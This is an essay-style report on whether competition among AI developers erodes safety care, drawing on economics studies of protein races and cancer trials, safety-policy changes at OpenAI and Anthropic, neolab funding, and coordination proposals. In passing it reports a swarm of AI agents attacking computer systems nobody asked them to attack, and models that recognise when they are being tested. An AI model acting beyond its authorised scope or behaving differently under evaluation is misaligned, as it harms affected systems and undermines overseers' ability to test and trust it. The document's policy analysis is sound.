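- **Quality:** an index of how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself.

In the most direct comparison, teams in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, and their structures were practically as good. Hill and Stein argue that this comparison misses most of the effect because scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and they may feel that threat whether or not a rival exists.

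They therefore estimated how attractive each protein was before anyone solved it, by predicting its citations from facts that scientists already knew, such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The more attractive proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, from a base rate of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

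Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality, reduces the effect by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many different proteins as possible. These groups publish journal articles on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The table shows how each group's work changed between the least and most attractive proteins:

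| | University and company laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

Scientists under weaker pressure spent more time on important proteins, while those under stronger pressure spent less. If the decline in quality among the structural-genomics groups reflects harder proteins, competition accounts for the remaining 0.39 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a typical structure from the 50th percentile of quality to about the 35th.

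The structural-genomics groups took about seven months on average, compared with 20 for the other laboratories, largely because they rarely wrote a paper. In this case, removing the race for publication let scientists give more time to the proteins that mattered most without slowing science overall.

The two groups differ in more than their fear of rivals, since the structural-genomics teams were larger and generally worked on simpler proteins. To isolate the effect of competition, Hill and Stein surveyed 309 structural biologists, randomly assigning them to be told that a competing team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a competitor was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score on an index of planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. A survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields gave broadly similar results. Respondents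 may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect on care could be larger.

Later researchers closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by submitting better versions of the same structures. But they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive was founded in 1971. AI developers can also retrain a flawed model, but retraining can't reverse a disaster that the model has already caused.

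Hill and Stein give three conditions for the same pattern to appear elsewhere. Researchers must agree on which projects are valuable, finishing second must carry a significant penalty, and extra time must improve the work. Frontier developers agree that more capable models are valuable. The penalty for finishing second is less certain, because scientific credit stays with whoever was first, while an AI customer can switch to a better model next month. A decisive lead in AGI would be more like scientific credit. Extra time improves safety only if developers can use it to learn something, which is becoming harder as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

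### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

The best-known allegation that competition has weakened safety testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious now.

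Competition is a plausible cause. OpenAI had fewer close rivals when it tested GPT-4 than in 2025, when Google, Meta and xAI were all releasing competing models. But its development process had also changed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and that experts still carried out "deep dives".

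A model that differs only slightly from the previous one may need less new testing, and software can finish in hours what takes people weeks, so fewer days of testing can mean more efficient testing. Automation is a less convincing explanation for the complaint that testers had fewer resources and did less thorough work. Competition could still be a cause, because OpenAI may have released models more often partly to keep up with its rivals.

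The accounts come from anonymous sources, and the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care. To tell the explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many staff hours and how much computing power went into testing each model, and how much the model differed from the previous one. The reports are reasonable evidence that testing periods became shorter, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason.

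Fast development can make testing less useful even if nobody cuts it. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in testing for biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are ready. More money would not help unless it made the studies faster.

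### Rules that depend on rivals

Some safety policies explicitly take competition into account. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

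A company could want this clause even if it didn't care about market share. If criminals can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to provide it protects fewer people. This reasoning is fairly strong for misuse, because a criminal needs only one source. It is much weaker for loss of control, since each company's system could fail independently and add to the danger.

The clause shows that OpenAI expected its standards to depend partly on what rivals did, but doesn't show that it has lowered them. If every developer adopted and followed the same clause, none could lower its standards first, because each would have to wait for a less careful rival to act. But a single developer without such a rule could still allow all the others to lower their standards. OpenAI's leaders would make the final decision on whether the conditions had been met, so outsiders would have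 to trust their judgement.

Some changes to safety policies have no obvious connection to competition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that in the same revision the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning. Its new criteria limit the framework to severe risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, and a company without rivals might make the change for the same reason.

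The law also limits how far a company can relax its rules. OpenAI has since published a separate framework that explains how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires, so it could abandon those more easily than the rest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has given the clearest statement that competition changed a developer's safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

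Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

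At the highest levels of capability, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own commitments. For AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even groups backed by the most powerful states could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. Its own security plan for such AI includes completing ambitious research projects, with no guarantee that they will meet that standard. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter recommendations in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

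In announcing the revision, Anthropic blamed three things besides competition: capability thresholds that had proved ambiguous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A company without rivals would face the same technical problems, but if it couldn't secure its next model, it could delay the model until it was secure. It would lose some revenue but no market share. A company with rivals has to choose between falling behind and breaking its promise. So besides being one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise, competition probably made the technical problems a reason too.

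The revision weakened a promise about the future, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's existing safeguards became weaker. The company writes that it has not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause alone. It plans to maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025, and says it could provide them on its own "at reasonable costs". It also added new duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and outside review in some circumstances.

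Anthropic therefore kept the cheap precautions and dropped the promise to wait alone, which would have been far more expensive to keep.

Anthropic's explanation still deserves some scepticism. Any developer can justify continuing by pointing to less careful rivals, and outsiders can't check whether it would have kept its promise if those rivals didn't exist. But a company that presents itself as the careful developer has something to lose by admitting that it will not pause alone. The admission is therefore better evidence than a general complaint about competition, though it is still the company's own account.

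### When developers hold back

Developers have also taken precautions they could have skipped. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If competition always pushed developers to do the minimum, they would have released those models without the added safeguards.

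Companies sometimes copy each other's precautions too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a model, and the spread of frameworks is only partly voluntary because laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them. Their spread is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when care is expensive.

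A more costly case came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The company gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time, which a simple theory that developers race to release would not predict.

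Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts such caution from a developer that knows it is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. About two months after Mythos's restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with additional safeguards. If its rivals were roughly on the trend, Anthropic could wait those two months with little risk of being overtaken.

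Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution. A major attack by one of its customers could have brought lawsuits, tighter regulation and bad publicity. The company could also restrict access while still developing stronger models and using them internally. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue to reduce a danger, but weak evidence that it would slow its research with a rival close behind.

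The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is stronger evidence on that point, because it held up development itself while rivals were close behind. Several AI leaders publicly called for a slower pace that same year, so Anthropic may have hoped that others would follow. The delay shows that competition has not made every costly precaution impossible, though a single delay by one company can't establish how developers usually behave.

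A better study would follow the same developer over time. If competition makes developers less careful, a developer is likely to test its models for longer when it has a comfortable lead and to cut testing when a rival catches up. Developers already know when testers first received each model, how many hours the testers spent on it and when it went on sale. If developers published those figures for every release, researchers could compare them with the size of the developer's lead, allowing for how much each model had changed and how much of the testing was automated.

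## Whether investors pay for slower or different research

A developer that works slowly needs investors who will wait for a return. It is hard to tell from the AI industry alone whether investors avoid slow projects, because unfunded projects leave little trace. Even a known funding gap could be due to unpromising science or low demand for the product. Cancer research is easier to study because doctors classify patients by the organ where the cancer began and how far it has spread. Economists can therefore see which groups of patients drug companies have neglected and estimate how long it would take to test a drug for them.

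### Cancer drugs that take years to test

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) matched American patients' survival rates with clinical trials from 1973 to 2011, for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Regulators usually approve a cancer drug only after a trial shows that it helps patients live longer. A benefit shows up quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but the trial has to run much longer if most would survive for a decade. For example, a company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

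Everyone prefers a quicker result, so a preference for short trials isn't a market failure in itself. Budish and colleagues give two reasons why companies might avoid long trials more than society would want. Managers may be too impatient. Companies also normally patent a drug before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the patent's 20-year term.

Suppose that each year of delay lowers a drug's value to society by 5%. If the drug reaches the market 3 years after the company patents it, the patent covers 58% of the drug's total value. If it takes 18 years, the patent covers only 10%. A company that discounts each year by a further 5% would see those shares as 36% and 4%. (The discount rates are invented, but the formula is the paper's.)

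AI developers rely less on patents, but secrecy also protects a method for only a limited time, because researchers change jobs and rivals copy what works. A laboratory that needs ten years to turn an idea into a product may have lost its lead by then.

The trial records fit this account. Patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. Patients whose cancer had not spread had a survival rate of about 70%, and about 6,000 trials were open to them. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across all the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

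Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, which are blood cancers. For these diseases, regulators often accept an early sign, such as a blood cell count, as a substitute endpoint for survival, so a trial can finish quickly even if the patients live for a long time.

At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers, and the number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a substitute endpoint saves little time, blood cancers did not have more trials, so an unrelated reason for the difference is less likely. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that cutting a year from the wait raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

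Public funders also prefer short trials, but less strongly. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies funded essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years. However, the sponsor is unknown for around half of all trials, and public funders may deliberately choose projects that companies have passed over. In that case, the gap would still be evidence that companies underinvest, but not a reliable measure of how much.

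Cancer prevention drugs support the same conclusion. US regulators had approved six such drugs when Budish and colleagues wrote. Four relied on surrogate endpoints, and public money funded most of the testing of the other two.

Shorter trials may also have saved lives. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both deadly and less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, explains how the team used this difference to estimate a loss of 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion.

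That figure measures what patients would have gained if every cancer had trials as short as those for blood cancers. It does not isolate the loss caused by corporate impatience, because even a perfectly patient funder would do more research if trials were shorter, and the study cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of patents.

Substitute endpoints help only if they predict the outcomes people care about. According to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, US regulators have used them about 194 times since 1992. About a third of those uses were the first for a particular type of cancer, and for these the link with survival was often weak or absent.

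AI developers can show investors early indicators of capability, such as a falling loss curve or a benchmark score, long before they have AGI. Safety has no measure that investors trust as much, so a safety project looks more like an 18-year trial. A poor safety measure might be worse than none, because it would draw money to systems that pass the test without being safe.

### Companies with no product and billions of dollars

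Several AI start-ups that investors call neolabs have raised a billion dollars or more. Neolabs are founded by researchers and funded for long-term technical work before they have a product or much revenue. The evidence from cancer suggests that research companies in roughly this position, with no product and no date for one, should struggle to raise money.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known company to seek investment for slower or different AI research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They promised to avoid distraction by "product cycles" and said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted that they had not explained how investors would earn a return.

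Investors funded SSI without an explanation. It raised $1 billion within four months. In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* put its value at $32 billion after a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks.

In July 2026 NVIDIA announced a further investment in SSI and said that access to its next generation of chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months. The announcement did not state the amount, but *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (eWeek, 2026) and reports from other outlets put it at $5 billion. Estimates of the total SSI has raised range from $7 billion to $8 billion.

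Nvidia's investment in SSI is weaker evidence of patience than an ordinary investor's would be. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI is expected to repay the investment, in effect, by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia can therefore recover some of its money long before SSI has anything to sell. Nvidia also saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before investing, which served as a substitute endpoint by providing early evidence about a project that might take many more years.

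SSI may be less insulated from commercial pressure than it promised. Globes reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, expected a first language model within days. But forecasts that account for events as late as mid-October still describe SSI as deliberately releasing no products.

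Outsiders can't be confident what the company's idea is. NVIDIA calls it a "new research direction" towards a powerful and well-aligned AI. Globes reports speculation that the model can change its own weights as it reads, and so keep learning after training ends. If that is right, the system would be closer to Turing's child machine than today's models are. It could also be harder to make safe by testing before release, because the model would keep changing after the tests.

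Safe Superintelligence is patient about products, but it isn't slow. It promised speed from the start, and the Nvidia deal gives it the means to move fast. Having no customers may even speed it up, since it can use computing power for research that other developers use to serve customers.

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have more clearly broken with current architectures. LeCun's AMI Labs, which is building world models, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for six neolabs. Ineffable, Silver's reinforcement learning company, raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) to date. Its backers include Nvidia, Google, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the British government's Sovereign AI fund. In June it announced a large cluster of Nvidia's next-generation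 chips on Google's cloud.

Other neolabs are much closer to the mainstream. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has released a language model with 975 billion parameters. Reflection AI has released a language model whose weights anyone can download. Only part of the money raised by neolabs is therefore for different ideas.

### How the sums compare

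Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised a combined $40 billion. It invests in several, including World Labs, and ends its survey by inviting founders to get in touch, so it has reasons to present the field as thriving. Its figure of $15 billion for companies pursuing general intelligence is plausible, though, because FutureSearch's totals for the five largest that have closed a funding round add up to nearly $17 billion.

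| Group | Money raised | Share of what frontier developers have raised |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | nearly $400 billion | 100% |
| All neolabs | $40 billion | 10% |
| Neolabs pursuing general intelligence | $15 billion | 4% |
| AMI Labs and Ineffable together | $2.1 billion | 0.5% |

The gap in spending is similar. At its recent rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, Anthropic would take about a year to spend everything the 40 neolabs have ever raised, and less than three weeks to spend everything AMI Labs and Ineffable have raised. The gap would be larger if this comparison included the data centres that the large cloud companies build with their own money.

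Alternatives may be adequately funded despite the gap, because an early-stage architecture may need only a few good researchers and many small experiments, in which case a frontier developer's budget would be wasteful. But the gap does limit what we can learn from the existing investments. If AMI Labs fails to match a system that cost a hundred times as much, nobody will know whether its idea was wrong or its budget was too small.

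Funding for alternatives is also growing quickly. By Radical's count, venture investment in AI model companies other than the frontier developers was below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024 and has recently been doubling every two quarters. Chollet's complaint about language models is less true of private investment now than it was in 2024.

Investors are newly funding many ideas, few of which are motivated by safety. Radical's list includes models that keep learning after release, models that draft whole blocks of text at once, and systems that search for an answer satisfying a set of constraints. Logical Intelligence is pursuing the last approach for problems where people need to verify the answer, so it is somewhat related to careful development. The list also includes companies trying to build AI that improves its own design, which is nearly the opposite of careful development.

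### Whether the neolabs are a bet against superintelligence

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, finds it puzzling that investors back these companies at all. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has a serious system. Its forecasts for when each company will first have a frontier model are very uncertain, with "never" inside the range for four of the six:

| Company | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile | Computing power expected at the end of 2028 |
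|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 gigawatts |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 gigawatts |

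(Discovery Loop, which the Google researcher Jeff Dean founded in August 2026, plans to automate research and may rely on other companies' models.)

If AI soon takes over AI research, the developers with the best models will pull further ahead, and a company that reaches the frontier in 2036 will be too late. FutureSearch concludes that people who fund neolabs must expect language models to plateau. It thinks they are betting on a narrow range of futures in which AI transforms the world but takes more than ten years to do so.

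The argument fits AMI Labs and Ineffable better than SSI. FutureSearch earlier estimated that superhuman AI would arrive around 2031, the same year as its median forecast for SSI's first frontier model. By those estimates, SSI has a reasonable chance of releasing that model in time.

FutureSearch also counts a company as having a frontier model if its model ranks in the top five on a recognised index, or if independent experts judge an unreleased model to be that good. It acknowledges that text-based rankings would miss much of what AMI Labs is trying to build. The late date for AMI Labs is therefore partly a forecast of when the company will build something like a language model, which it may never want to do.

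Investors can also back a neolab without expecting it to succeed. Radical says most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but one that does may pay for a whole portfolio. Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that scaling produces AGI first and makes a neolab's shares worthless. If scaling stalls, the investor gives the neolab a 10% chance of success, so its overall chance of success is 2%. At a 10% discount rate over ten years, the investor breaks even if success multiplies the value of the shares by about 130.

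For a neolab worth $4 billion, that would mean growing to about $520 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached valuations in the hundreds of billions, so the bet isn't absurd. At SSI's 2025 valuation of $32 billion, the company would have to become worth more than $4 trillion. An investor at that price needs to believe in much better odds or a much shorter wait. (These calculations ignore the new shares that a company issues as it raises more money, which make the target higher still.)

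A neolab is worth more to an investor who also owns part of a frontier developer. If scaling stalls, shares in frontier developers will probably fall just as the alternatives become valuable, so a small stake in an alternative works like insurance. Alphabet has backed SSI, and its subsidiary Google has backed Ineffable, while Google trains some of the strongest models built on current architectures. Alphabet's investments therefore look more like hedges than bets against language models. The weak point in FutureSearch's argument is that it doesn't clearly distinguish a hedge from a main bet.

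Investors may not have to wait for the technology either. They can sell their shares to someone more optimistic, or a larger company may buy the neolab for its researchers. Radical treats such a purchase as the middle case between success and failure. The purchase repays some investors, but it is not evidence that anyone was willing to wait for the research. It may also end the research if the buyer moves the team to its own models.

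For the same reason, raising money once doesn't guarantee that investors will be patient later. Radical lists the next round of computing costs among the main risks for a neolab. A company without revenue has to persuade investors each time it needs more money, and this will be harder if its results come slowly while language models keep improving.

### Public and charitable money

Long cancer trials depend on public funders such as the National Cancer Institute, and AI has no equivalent of comparable size. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme built around mathematical guarantees. LawZero, the non-profit developing Bengio's Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, less than 3% of what Ineffable raised in its first round.

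These funders can support work that offers no return to its owner, such as a safety method that every developer can use for free. LawZero has no shareholders waiting for a sale, so it can also test an approach that may turn out not to work. But it could not train a frontier model on a budget of that size. Its most realistic way to have influence is to develop something that a large company or a government will pay to build.

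Governments can also behave like other investors. Britain's Sovereign AI fund took a direct stake in Ineffable before the company had a product. Britain gains if the company succeeds, and British researchers have a reason to stay. The investment adds to the variety of AI research, but it also puts public money behind another competitor in the race to superintelligence, which Silver is trying to win with a different method.

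### Who would pay for deliberate slowness

The neolabs ask investors for time because their ideas aren't ready, not to fund delay for its own sake, and they speed up when they think the ideas are ready. Sutskever justified the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". A small team working slowly on a different architecture may become another fast competitor as soon as the architecture shows promise.

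Investors have a financial reason to prefer funding a new architecture over funding a year of extra caution. They would own part of whatever the architecture earns, but the benefit of caution goes mostly to other people, and investors can't own a share of it.

Developers that chose to wait have therefore had to pay for the delay themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case. A company with billions in revenue can afford a pause of that length if its shareholders tolerate it, but a neolab with no revenue would use up its investors' money.

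Since 1984, US law has made waiting less expensive for some drug companies by restoring half a year of patent protection for each year their product spent in clinical trials, up to five years. Budish and colleagues think the best policy would go further, with subsidies that also rise with the length of the wait. A government could apply the same principle to AI by paying most for the safety studies that take longest, such as laboratory trials of biological risk that finish after newer models have appeared.

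Such a subsidy would produce more slow research but would not slow anything else. Drug companies spend years on trials because regulators won't let any company sell a new drug without them. An AI developer that accepted public money for a two-year study would still have to decide whether to delay its next model until the results came in, knowing its rivals would not have to wait.

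## Whether developers can slow down together

A developer that pauses for a safety study loses much less if its rivals have to pause too. During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers publicly called for slower development, and company employees and the US government also became involved. By early December the only limits on the pace of development in force were those Anthropic had placed on itself.

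### What one firm's restraint achieves

Gan tests a promise by a single firm in the takeoff model, where three equal firms race and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. One firm cuts the share of its computing power that it spends on capability research, and the other two respond in whatever way suits them best. Gan compares the result with that of a rule holding all three firms to the same share.

| Restrained firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one firm achieves |
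|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the share that would maximise the three firms' joint profits. Most of the fall in risk from 75% to 57% happens because the restrained firm's own system becomes safer. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for about four points of the fall.

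By Gan's formulas, if only one firm keeps such a promise, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, even though its business is more likely to survive, while each rival's expected value more than doubles. If all three firms followed the rule, each would be worth more than three times as much as in the race. But a firm that then secretly returned to full speed would gain another 40% or so and cut each rival's value by two-thirds. Rivals therefore have good reason to doubt a promise they can't check.

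Rivals don't always slow down when one firm does. The slowdown improves each rival's chance of winning. This moves their odds closer to even, where a little extra speed changes the odds most, so they have more reason to hurry. But they also have more reason to slow down, because they expect to be richer. A small improvement in their odds adds proportionally less to what they have, and they would lose more in a catastrophe.

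With N firms, the second effect is stronger if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one firm's ordinary business. In that case, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. For three firms the threshold is 3, which is also the relative prize value Gan assumes, so a small cut by one firm leaves the others' pace unchanged. For four firms it is 8. If one of many developers slows down, the others could therefore speed up unless the prize is very large.

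Amodei thinks one company's example has more influence than this. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". It is a plausible way to spread precautions that cost a company less than losing good researchers. Waiting several months costs far more, and a rival gains directly by not waiting.

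Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. Giansiracusa, a critic, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk in particular would never agree to one (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

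In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

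A statement like this doesn't change what any firm earns by going faster, so it achieves nothing by itself if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. It could matter in the coordination problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where each firm holds back if it expects the others to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing mechanisms for doing so before the government stepped in.

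Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

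His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

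The first step doesn't slow anyone down, but it could make a later promise to slow down believable. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to the call, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Musk's response counts somewhat against the prediction that he would never slow down, though a company that supports a general slowdown gives up nothing until someone has to start.

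The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed it. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that those controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator provides a further check, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

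The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has no penalties and no provision on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Gan objects that each company still gains as much from speeding up as before, so racing firms would go faster and lose part of any safety benefit from the audits.

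Amodei views the accord more favourably, as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which he considers essential for verifying any commitment on pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint only if they see each other's progress soon enough, so inspections could be useful even before anyone agrees to limit the pace of development. Gan's model can't capture this benefit because its firms never respond to what they learn.

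The accord would need changes to do this job well. Companies don't have to publish their audit results, and an auditor who checks safety controls may not measure how much computing power goes into capability research. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. That would make it harder for companies to abandon the audits, but each company would still choose its own pace of development unless the government also limited it.

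### A wait before using new models for research

Amodei proposed such a limit on November 30, in an outline for federal legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and government power to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. He also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

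One reward for speed is that a developer whose model is good at AI research can use it to build the next one sooner, which gives it an even better research tool. A waiting period before using a new model for research delays each turn of this cycle. If that were the only rule, the developer could still sell the model during the wait, so it would lose less than if it had to postpone the release.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time the proposal would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group whose figures Gan uses. These are median estimates from wide ranges, and they assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model:

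| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's model estimates that the company's six-week delay to pretraining pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is still evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost, but it gives little reason to think that one company's pause in training slows AI down.

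Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Anthropic's models come before the critical point, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. The true delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

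Putting Lifland's longer delays into Gan's model gives a rough idea of the incentives. Suppose a waiting rule lengthens the takeoff by 3.5 to 5 months, and firms don't make up the lost time in some other way:

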